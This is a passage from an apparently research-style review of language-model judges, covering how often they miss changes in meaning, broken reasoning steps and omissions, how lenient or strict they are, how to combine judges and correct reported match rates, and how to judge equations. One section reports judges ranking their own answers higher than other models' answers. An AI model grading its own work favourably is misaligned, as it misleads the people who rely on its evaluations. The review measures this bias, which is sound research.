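The average sensitivity of 0.319 may not apply to language model judges in general. The seven judges were all small or inexpensive models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, and a leading model might do considerably better. Even among these seven, sensitivity ranged from 0.09 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.56 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some judges' grades also clustered on a few values, so a judge may have detected a change without giving a different grade.

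### Why the two results differ

BIOME-Bench seems to show that judges notice changes in meaning, while Chen and colleagues found that judges mostly miss them. The two studies gave their judges different tasks. BIOME-Bench gave Qwen3-32B the correct explanation, so the model could find a replaced protein by comparing two texts. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether a claim went further than its evidence, and gave them no correct version to compare it with.

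The edits also differed. BIOME-Bench replaced parts of the mechanism, possibly several at a time, while Chen and colleagues made one edit that kept all the parts. In the explanation of bone cells, BIOME-Bench's method might replace STAT3 with another protein, and Chen and colleagues' method might change "MYCL can rescue the defect" to "MYCL always rescues the defect".

The outcomes also aren't on the same scale. A fall in the average grade from 4.89 to 2.82 may include many drops of about a point, some of which wouldn't count as a changed verdict under a strict threshold.

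The results are therefore compatible. The simplest reading is that judges usually notice when an explanation names the wrong parts but often miss a change in how widely or firmly it applies. But nobody has tested both kinds of edit on the same judge with the same references, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the edits rather than from the missing reference or the weaker judges.

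Whether a judge should respond to a change in wording also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A judge of mechanistic equivalence would be right to ignore the deletion of "may", which changes how confident an explanation is but leaves the parts, activities and causal order the same. Deleting "under low oxygen" does change the mechanism, because one that operates only under low oxygen differs from one that always operates. The judges in Chen and colleagues' study missed 62% of deletions of such conditions.

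### Broken steps in a chain of reasoning

A mechanism usually has several steps, and each has to follow from the ones before. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested whether judges notice when a step doesn't follow. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step correct, and had a language model rewrite one step near the middle to look plausible but no longer follow from the earlier steps. Typically, the model changed "add 19x" to "subtract 19x" or altered a number.

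In one task, the judge saw the solution up to and including the altered step and said whether that step followed. In another, it saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions, so they measured false alarms as well as missed errors.

| Judge | Caught the altered step | False alarms on original steps | Found the step in the whole solution | False alarms on whole solutions |
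|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks first on the altered steps alone but last after we subtract false alarms, with a difference of 65 percentage points, compared with 71 for GPT-4.1 and 82 for o4-mini. Reading whole solutions was much harder for all three. They reported an error in 40% to 55% of solutions that contained none, so an evaluator who asks a judge to look for any flaw in a long explanation can expect many false alarms.

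o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of altered steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, but 81% of the 37 steps with moderate rewording. The altered steps it caught also had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 against 0.139). This suggests that broken steps may be harder to catch in biological mechanisms, which are described mostly in words, though Mittal and Arike note that their method hasn't been tried on scientific reasoning.

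Judges had even more trouble noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle region of each solution, which removes six steps from a typical 13-step solution. The judges still graded what remained between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4 for completeness, on average. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see the original solution and which steps had been deleted. There were no human grades for comparison, but the difference suggests that seeing the original solution helps a judge notice omissions.

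### Swapped terms and negations

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) corrupted 1,001 answers to science questions from the Reddit forum AskScience. They negated a claim in 527 answers and swapped a term for a related one, such as "DNA" for "RNA", in the other 474. They then asked models to mark the error without showing them the original answer.

GPT-4o located 66% of the negations and 47% of the swapped terms. Llama-3.3-70B showed a much larger gap, at 69% and 13%. Wang and colleagues explain that a negation is visible in the grammar, while spotting a swapped technical term takes knowledge of the subject.

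The scoring somewhat favored negations, however. A marked passage counted as correct only if it overlapped enough with the true passage, which was a whole sentence for negations but only the swapped term for swaps. A model that marked the entire sentence around a swapped term would usually fail, even though it had found the right place. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how precisely the models marked passages.

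Wang and colleagues also showed models the original and corrupted answers side by side and asked which was wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers see this as a challenge to using language models as judges. It certainly counts against using them without a reference. A judge that is told which text is the reference has an easier job, because it only has to detect that the texts differ in a way that matters and doesn't have to determine that DNA is the right answer.

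*ReFACT* also shows why people need to check the edits in a paraphrase-and-corruption test. Human checkers found that only 57% to 58% of the automatic corruptions in its final batch were both plausible and false. Keeping the rest would have meant counting some correct answers as mistakes, because a judge is right to accept a "corruption" that is still true. Paraphrases can go wrong too. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which claim something new. In 67% of the first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most of the annotators saw a change in what was claimed. BIOME-Bench's edits may have been cleaner, but without a human check we can't tell how many of its judge's apparent mistakes were due to faulty edits.

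### Shared words and shared ideas

Edited texts are artificial, so it helps to know how judges compare independently written texts. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) studied comments that teachers and language models had written on students' essays and mathematical reasoning. Experts saw three comments on the same work at a time and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the others. They made 458 choices for the essays and 640 for the mathematics.

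The 2025 preprint of *IDEAlign* uses these choices to rank pairs from most to least similar, then correlates that ranking with the rankings from automatic methods. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar numbers count as similar.

| Method | Essay feedback | Mathematical reasoning |
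|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Embedding (MiniLM-L6) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Embedding (GPT2-XL) | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4.1, asked whether two comments are similar | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1, asked for the odd one out | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Experts' choices, resampled | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Judges agreed with the experts better than word overlap did, as they did on the French medical answers. Embeddings were unreliable, and close to useless on mathematical reasoning. But the judges' performance depended heavily on the question format. With a yes-or-no question, which many evaluators use to compare scientific explanations, GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a small embedding model on essay feedback. The odd-one-out format did best, although it had the advantage of matching the experts' task.

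Even in that format, GPT-4.1 was much less consistent than the experts. On mathematical reasoning, it matched the majority choice in 71% of the cases experts found easy and 44% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 33%. Nam and colleagues recommend using judges to sort comments for human review, which seems right for that level of agreement.

They also rewrote two informal comments in a more formal style without changing their content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those from two judges changed by 5% or less. This result is encouraging for the use of judges, but two comments are far too few to establish the size of the effect.

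None of these studies directly tests whether shared terminology can make a judge accept the wrong mechanism. *IDEAlign* concerns teachers' comments, and its pairs weren't chosen to have the same terms and different ideas. The corrupted answers in *ReFACT* are more relevant because they keep nearly all the words of the originals, and Wang and colleagues found that BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings, gave scores above 0.85 to text that reversed the facts. But the models in that study never compared a candidate with a reference. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) does use a reference, and it keeps a small change in meaning fixed while varying its position, the surrounding text and the prompt's definition of similarity. It doesn't vary whether the two texts use the same technical terms.

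Direct tests on scientific explanations are scarce. A good one would vary the mechanism and the terminology separately, as in the example of SGK1. Suppose a judge gave these results:

| Candidate | Same protein names | Other names for the same proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Accepts 95% | Accepts 80% |
| Different mechanism | Accepts 30% | Accepts 5% |

Changing the mechanism lowers acceptance by 65 percentage points with the original names and by 75 with new ones. Changing only the names lowers it by 15 points when the mechanism is right and by 25 when it is wrong. The judge responds mostly to the mechanism, but it still accepts 30% of wrong explanations that keep the original names. A test that compared only paraphrases using the original names with corruptions using new ones would yield acceptance rates of 95% and 5%, which couldn't be used to measure the effect of the names.

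## Are judges too lenient, and can that be corrected?

Researchers call a judge lenient if it accepts wrong explanations, gives full credit to partly right ones, or gives higher scores overall than experts do. These three faults don't always occur together. Suppose experts find that 90 of 100 candidates are equivalent to their references and ten are not. A judge that accepts five of the ten wrong candidates and rejects ten of the 90 right ones has a false acceptance rate of 50%, but it accepts only 85 candidates in total, fewer than the experts did.

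### Short answers with a reference

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that measured leniency, using a task on which people hardly disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges (11 language models and two simple text-matching rules) marked the answers right or wrong against lists of accepted answers. In a check on 1,200 answers, individual human markers agreed with the majority of three markers 98.5% of the time.

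To estimate leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the right verdict on some share of the answers and guesses on the rest. Leniency is the chance that the judge marks an answer "correct" when it guesses, so 0.5 is neutral. It was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically to judge.

The judges had the most trouble with partial answers. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B rejected at least 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% and 23% of answers that gave too little detail. One example is a list of the Tudor monarchs that says "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Many teachers would accept that list, so some of this leniency is a disagreement about how much detail to require.

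The best judges nevertheless made more false rejections than false acceptances. Under the guessing model, this happens when the share of wrong answers is below one minus the judge's leniency, because the judge then has many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. The share would have to be below 31% for GPT-4 Turbo and below 10% for Llama-3 70B. Several of the models that produced the answers were small, so a share below 10% seems low, and the guessing model may not describe Llama-3 70B well.

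Later work found that the direction of the errors depends on the judge and the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models check Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very difficult questions against the correct answers. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. False acceptances made up 81% of their errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. On the 124 questions where nearly all the combinations agreed, GPT-5.5 made only false rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash made only false acceptances. But for most questions, a verdict counted as correct if at least 90% of these same combinations gave it, so the study can't be used to detect errors that the judges share.

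### Explanations of software failures

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) compared language model judges with people on explanations of why a program fails. GPT-5 mini wrote three explanations for each of eight bugs. Twelve participants, mostly graduate students in computer science, read a short description of the true cause and then passed or failed each of the 24 explanations on four criteria. Three judges marked each explanation 12 times on the same criteria. The table gives the share of passes.

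| Criterion | People | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 87% | 94% | 96% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Helps a developer act | 90% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Is brief | 58% | 84% | 88% | 99% |

The judges were more generous than people in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the gap was largest for brevity. GPT-5 mini was slightly stricter than people about whether an explanation identified the problem, even though it had written the explanations.

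Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable substitute for people on every criterion except brevity, but the evidence for this is weak. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with individual participants 91%, 78% and 90% of the time on the other three criteria, and none of the judges did better than that. The published figures also imply that each explanation was passed by at least half of the participants on each of those three criteria, because the average size of the majority equals the pass rate. So the study had no explanation that most participants thought had missed the problem. It provides evidence that the judges give higher scores overall, but it can't be used to test whether they would falsely accept such an explanation.

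*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on wrong explanations as well as correct ones. Human experts labelled the feedback that six models gave on 366 faulty student programs, and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Fourteen judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). The judges had to work out the bug themselves, which is harder than comparing a candidate with a reference. Newer models may well do better.

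Judges are also lenient about partial success when they grade things other than explanations. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, and such errors made up two thirds of the total.

### Judges that are too strict

Some judges are too strict, as GPT-5.1 was on the French medical answers and the judge in *Beyond Case Law* was on legal ones. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, a linguist reviewed the errors of a judge called POLLUX and found that it had marked 37 answers too low and 21 too high.

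A model's strictness can also change from one task to another. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges checked the same statements about answers to questions on office documents. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Gemini was stricter than GPT-5.4 here, but it gave higher scores than GPT-5.4 to most agents' notes on circuits. An evaluator therefore has to measure a model's leniency on the explanations in question.

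### Preference for its own answers

A judge may be lenient towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the models' names hidden. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven models did on average, by a mean of 1.22 places. The preference persisted when the judges had no scoring criteria, and showing them the names reduced it by only 0.09 places.

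Comparing the ranks that different judges give the same answer removes the effect of differences in quality between answers. But without rankings from doctors, we don't know which judge was wrong. A model that favors a certain drug will recommend it and rate that recommendation highly, and the drug may be the best choice.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. This ratio corrects for general leniency, which the comparison on German medical answers did not. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failure if it was their own. GPT-5's ratio on programming tests was 20, but its verdicts there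 were 97% accurate, so the ratio compares two low error rates.

On medical conversations, with a majority vote of five judges as the standard, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to ten points. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, with a ratio of 0.71. Such preferences have less influence when the judge is given a reference explanation, and on circuit summaries they affected only a few items per agent. It is still safer to choose a judge from a different model family than the systems being compared.

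### Stricter instructions, lists and examples

Telling a judge to be strict has unpredictable effects. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, told 17 open models to act as a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". On a computer vision exam, this raised the average error of 14 of them to more than three times the average gap between two human graders. Three models gave almost every student zero. On a machine learning exam, where most models had been too generous, the same instruction made seven of the 17 more accurate. The rules did more damage than the harsh tone, and the ban on partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 became stricter on the first exam but kept grading.

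Specific checks work better than a general demand for strictness. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges assessed reports, some of which omitted a finding. When asked only for a verdict, Claude Sonnet passed all the reports with a missing finding and Claude Opus passed 75% of them. With six hand-written checks, the judges caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports. Requiring the top mark on a general five-point scale was far less dependable. Under that rule, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Opus passed 79%. However, whoever writes the checks has to anticipate the errors.

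A judge can also list the differences between two explanations before giving its verdict. This may not be enough, since judges in *RealMath-Eval* sometimes did not penalize errors they had named. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested ways to detect omissions in clinical notes. Giving the judge a list of the facts that should appear raised its detection score from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate "present" or "absent" label for every fact raised it to 0.786. This suggests asking the judge for a verdict on each part and causal link of an explanation, then using a fixed rule to combine those verdicts into a final one.

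Asking a judge for faults also produces false complaints, as Mittal and Arike found with whole solutions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, reduced false complaints by about a seventh by numbering the sentences of the source text and requiring a citation for each complaint. Stating the requirements that the answer had to meet reduced them most. A judge of explanations could likewise be required to quote the sentence in the reference that each alleged difference contradicts.

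Examples graded by experts can show a judge how strict to be. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts included examples, but also more instructions, so the examples may not be the only cause of the drop in false acceptances. The evidence for training on examples is clearer. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models on about 3,900 answers that people had graded. All five then agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human grader would, and harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. However, few benchmarks of scientific explanations have close to 3,900 expert verdicts.

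### When two judges must both accept

Khan and colleagues' rule of keeping the lower of two scores means that a task summary passes only if both judges accept it. Suppose the judges' false acceptance rates are a₁ and a₂ and their false rejection rates are r₁ and r₂. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

false acceptance = a₁a₂

false rejection = r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂

With a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5% for each judge, the pair wrongly accepts 4% and wrongly rejects 9.75%. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the judges' false acceptances, the combined rate becomes

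a₁a₂ + ρ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a realistic value for ρ. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to comparing explanations. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

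The table applies this correlation to both kinds of error. (Kohli measured it for all errors together, so the third row is only an illustration.)

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | Errors in 100 pairs, 50 equivalent | Errors in 100 pairs, 90 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 5% | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Both accept, independent errors | 4% | 9.8% | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Both accept, correlation 0.39 | 10.2% | 7.9% | 9.1 | 8.1 |
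| Both accept, identical errors | 20% | 5% | 12.5 | 6.5 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, adding a second judge halves the false acceptances instead of cutting them by four fifths. The second judge also increases the total number of errors when most pairs are equivalent, although an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false claims may accept that. Asking the same model twice helps very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by Qwen3 models.

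Larger panels have the same problem. A majority of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected raised this to 31%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### Correcting a reported match rate

Known error rates allow an evaluator to correct a total even when individual verdicts remain unreliable. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the true share of candidates that match their references, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The judge accepts most of the true matches and some of the others, so the observed match rate is

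p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − r − a)

If the judge accepts 60% of candidates, wrongly rejecting 5% of true matches and wrongly accepting 20% of non-matches, the estimated true match rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 53%. As a check, 53.3 true matches in 100 candidates produce 50.7 acceptances and the other 46.7 candidates produce 9.3, for a total of 60.

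The two kinds of error cancel out when the true match rate θ equals a / (a + r), which is 80% here. The same judge overstates the match rate below that point and understates it above. If the true rate is 95%, the judge reports about 91%. A judge with a high false acceptance rate can therefore make a very good system look worse than it is.

The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one. Suppose the 60% comes from 500 pairs, and the error rates come from expert verdicts on 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs. An approximate 95% interval for the true rate then runs from 45% to 61%, which includes the uncorrected 60%. In this case, labelling more non-equivalent pairs would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten pairs of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

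*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the study used these rates to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. If the judge calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected estimate is zero, because false acceptances alone could account for all of them. That threshold comes from three errors in 94 pairs, so the actual false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

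The formula can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared, as they did for long and short medical answers. Suppose system A truly matches 50% of references and system B 45%. The judge wrongly accepts 20% of A's failures but 35% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong explanations are closer to the reference. It wrongly rejects 5% of each system's matches.

| System | True match rate | Judge's match rate | Corrected with A's error rates |
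|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 62% | 56% |

B leads by 4.5 points in the raw scores. The correction widens this false lead to 6 points because it divides any leftover error by 1 − r − a, which is less than 1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such differences when Gemma 4 31B judged answers from two smaller models. On mathematics, 1 − r − a was similar for both models, at 0.64 and 0.67, but on biology it was 0.18 for one and 0.53 for the other. In one comparison, using shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − r − a separately for each system and reporting the difference.

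Another method corrects the judge's acceptance rate for each system using expert labels on a sample of that system's candidates. Suppose experts accept 45 of 100 candidates from system B and the judge accepts 62 of the same 100. The judge's rate is 17 points too high on this sample, so if it accepts 63% of all B's candidates, the corrected estimate is 46%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method stayed reliable even when the judge's error rates differed between systems. The method requires new expert labels for every system, but collecting them is also the only way to find out whether error rates measured on one system can be used for another.

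## Can judges be trusted when the explanation is an equation?

Measuring a judge's leniency takes expert labels, which are scarce and sometimes wrong. When the explanation is an equation, an evaluator can often do without them. For example, algebra shows that 1 − 1/(1+x) equals x/(1+x), and anyone can check this by trying a few values of x. Equations are therefore a good test of judges, and there are plenty to use because many AI systems now do symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements.

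### Algebra and numerical probing

A computer algebra system is a program that manipulates formulas instead of calculating with numbers. To compare two formulas, it subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the difference simplifies to zero, the formulas are equivalent. This always works for polynomials and fractions of polynomials, because the system can multiply everything out and compare coefficients.

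Subtracting one formula from another and simplifying can't always settle whether they are equal when the formulas are richer. The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide, for every formula built from x, rational numbers, π, ln 2, sums, products and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions, whether the formula is always zero. In practice, a system may also fail to find the right steps. A leftover term therefore doesn't show that the two formulas differ.

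Numerical probing means putting the same inputs into both formulas and comparing the outputs. A single disagreement larger than the rounding error, at an input where both formulas are supposed to hold, proves that they differ. Agreement usually proves much less, although two polynomials in x of degree five or less must be identical if they agree at six points. Probing is therefore good for refuting equivalence, but algebra is better for confirming it.

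Probing fails when the inputs cover too narrow a range, especially if the test allows small errors. The formulas 2x/(2+x) and 1 − e^(−x) differ by less than 1% for x from 0 to 0.35, but at x = 10 they give 1.67 and 1.00.

*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a system that searches for differential equations. If two candidate equations predict different values for the same experiment, at least one of them must be off by at least half the difference. The system therefore runs its next experiment where its candidates disagree most. An evaluator can likewise compare a candidate with a reference by searching for the input where they differ most, instead of choosing inputs at random.

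The difference can be large. On one of Abhyankar and colleagues' two benchmarks, the equations found by SINDy, an older method, had a median error of 0.0005 when reconstructing trajectories but 0.51 in the generalisation test. On this scale, always predicting the average gives an error of 1.

### A pair that is equal on part of its domain

The formulas √(x² + 2x + 1) and x + 1 always have the same absolute value, because the expression under the root is (x + 1)². But they have opposite signs when x is less than −1, because a square root is never negative.

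| x | √(x² + 2x + 1) | x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | −2 |
| −6 | 5 | −5 |

The formulas are equal when x is at least −1 and have opposite signs below that. They are the same law if x is a concentration, which can't be negative, but different laws if x is a displacement, which can be less than −1.

A computer algebra system will reduce the difference between the two expressions to zero if the evaluator declares x positive, but not if x could be any number. Probing also depends on the choice of domain. Inputs between 0 and 10 will never reveal a difference, but 45% of random inputs between −10 and 10 will, so the chance that ten of these all fail to reveal it is only about 0.3%. The evaluator has to state the domain, much as someone comparing explanations in words has to state the granularity.

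In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) created 111 of the 239 problems by solving known physics equations for a different variable. For example, the energy of an oscillator, E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x², becomes a formula for its mass, m = 4E/((ω² + ω₀²)x²), which is undefined at x = 0. Because rearranging can introduce square roots and denominators, they removed data points outside the new equation's domain. A judge that sees only the two formulas can't tell which inputs the comparison should cover.

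Equations that describe surfaces can also be compared by their shapes. *SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) samples many points on the candidate and reference surfaces and measures how far each point is from the other surface. The Chamfer distance averages the squared distances in each direction and adds the two averages. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance found. For example, x² + y² + z² = R² describes a sphere, but a candidate that keeps only the positive root for z describes only the upper half. Comparing that half with the whole sphere gives a Chamfer distance of about 0.21R² and a Hausdorff distance of about 1.41R before any alignment.

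Both scores match equations for the same sphere even when they are written differently. But Kabra and colleagues first align the surfaces to remove differences in position, orientation and size, so a large sphere and a small one also match. This is correct if the radius is a fitted constant, but not if it is part of the discovery.

### What happens to the constants

Neither method can ignore fitted constants by itself, so evaluators often replace them with placeholders, which turns both 3x/(7+x) and 5x/(2+x) into ax/(b+x).

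Placeholders can hide important differences between equations. If an exponent counts as a constant, an inverse-square law of gravity becomes indistinguishable from an inverse-cube law. If a placeholder can be negative, e^(kt) covers both growth and decay. Even with ordinary constants, Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* that slightly different coefficients can produce substantially different behaviour in the long run. For example, e^t and e^(1.01t) differ by 1% at t = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 at t = 100.

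A language model can, in principle, recognise that an exponent of 2 is part of the law while a factor of 3.7 was fitted to the data. It can also compare a formula with a Python program that computes the same thing. These abilities are good reasons to use a language model to judge equations, if its verdicts are accurate.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. They removed comments from the candidates, replaced constants with placeholders, and had the judge reason about each pair before answering yes or no. Two of the researchers checked 130 problems, and the judge's verdict matched theirs on 123 (94.6%). The figure dates from April 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

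GPT-4o's agreement with the authors on 123 of the 130 candidates is also hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates were correct. The best system in the benchmark found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations, and many systems found almost none. Suppose 13 of the 130 candidates were correct. A judge that rejected everything would then agree with the authors on 117, six fewer than GPT-4o. And if all seven of GPT-4o's errors were false acceptances, the measured success rate would be 15% instead of 10%.

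Xia, Sun and Liu (2025), in *SR-Scientist*, added a safeguard by running their judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, ten times on each pair. They accepted unanimous verdicts and had a person decide the rest. In a preliminary study of 121 cases, unanimous verdicts matched human ones 98.3% of the time.

That figure leaves out the split votes, which are presumably the hardest cases, so it applies only when the judge is consistent. Sending the split votes to people is sensible, but repeated voting can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

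Hu and colleagues point out that the highest symbolic accuracy in Xia and colleagues' study was 7.75%, or 10 of 129 problems. A judge that rejected every equation from that system would be right 92% of the time. The same system's equations predicted the test data to within 1% on 48% of the problems, once the worst 5% of predictions were set aside. Most of its accurate equations therefore had the wrong form, and a judge that took a good fit as a sign of equivalence would accept many of them.

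Abhyankar and colleagues give limited partial credit when they measure symbolic accuracy. A dynamical system may need several equations, one for each changing quantity. The researchers replace the coefficients with generic constants, check each equation separately, and average the results, so a system with two of its three equations right scores 67%. Their method reached 70.8% on one benchmark and 69.5% on the other. These averages can't be compared with the share of single equations that Xia and colleagues' system recovered.

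GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B were checked against small sets of human verdicts, but a computer could generate thousands of labelled pairs of formulas. An evaluator could make an equivalent pair by rewriting a formula with valid algebra, and a non-equivalent pair by changing one operator and testing inputs to confirm that the outputs differ. The evaluator could then measure false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, and choose how many pairs of each kind to include.

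### Real and parallel worlds

The most thorough check of judges on equations is in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026). It uses 118 problems in six disciplines, assembled from 381 papers and about 8 million data points. Each problem comes in two versions.

On real-world problems, an AI agent gets existing measurements and tries to find a law that predicts new ones better than the published formulas do. There is no single right answer. Software scores the fit, and a judge checks the law against a list of scientific requirements, such as never giving a negative output.

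In the parallel world, a simulator generates the data from a hidden law, which is a published formula with a new structural change. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might get an extra term for the energy lost over distance. The agent starts with no data, chooses which inputs to query, and submits a formula as Python code. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares the submission with the hidden law and grades it on five levels.

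| Grade | What the submission recovers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or the submission is invalid |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or a trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The whole hidden law, with consistent signs and scales |

The judge can run small numerical probes, but it is instructed to penalise a missing term even if the predictions are close. Rewriting an equation algebraically does not lower the score. Coefficients only affect whether an explanation scores 0.75 or 1, unless a wrong sign or size changes the mechanism.

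The grades capture partial progress that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all fourteen models recovered the published formula but none recovered the full hidden law. A yes-or-no judge would have failed all fourteen, the same verdict it would have given random formulas.

Huang and colleagues checked the judges by having five researchers with scientific training label 135 submissions for each of three tasks, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. They took 15 submissions from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's grades. They used the experts' majority verdict as the standard, or the median if there was no majority. In the third task, GPT-4.1 judged whether a formula that a model wrote from memory matched the published one.

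| Task | Verdicts | Exact agreement | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa between two experts, average and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a formula from memory match the published one? | 135 | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Does the law meet a scientific requirement? | 892 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| How much of the hidden law does the submission recover? | 135 | 66.7% | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

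The last row has the highest kappa but by far the lowest exact agreement. This is because its kappa uses squared weights, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level.

The judge matched the experts exactly on 90 of the 135 submissions, was one level off on 43, and was further off on two. If those two were two levels off, the average penalty is (43 × 1 + 2 × 4)/135, or 0.38. Huang and colleagues spread the sample across the grades and combined the two lowest, so we can assume that the judge and the experts each used four levels equally often. Random pairs of grades would then have an average penalty of 2.5, which gives a kappa of 1 − 0.38/2.5, or 0.85, close to the published 0.84.

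The same assumptions show how much depends on the weights.

| Penalty for an error | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The same for every error | 0.56 |
| Number of levels | 0.72 |
| Number of levels, squared | 0.85 |

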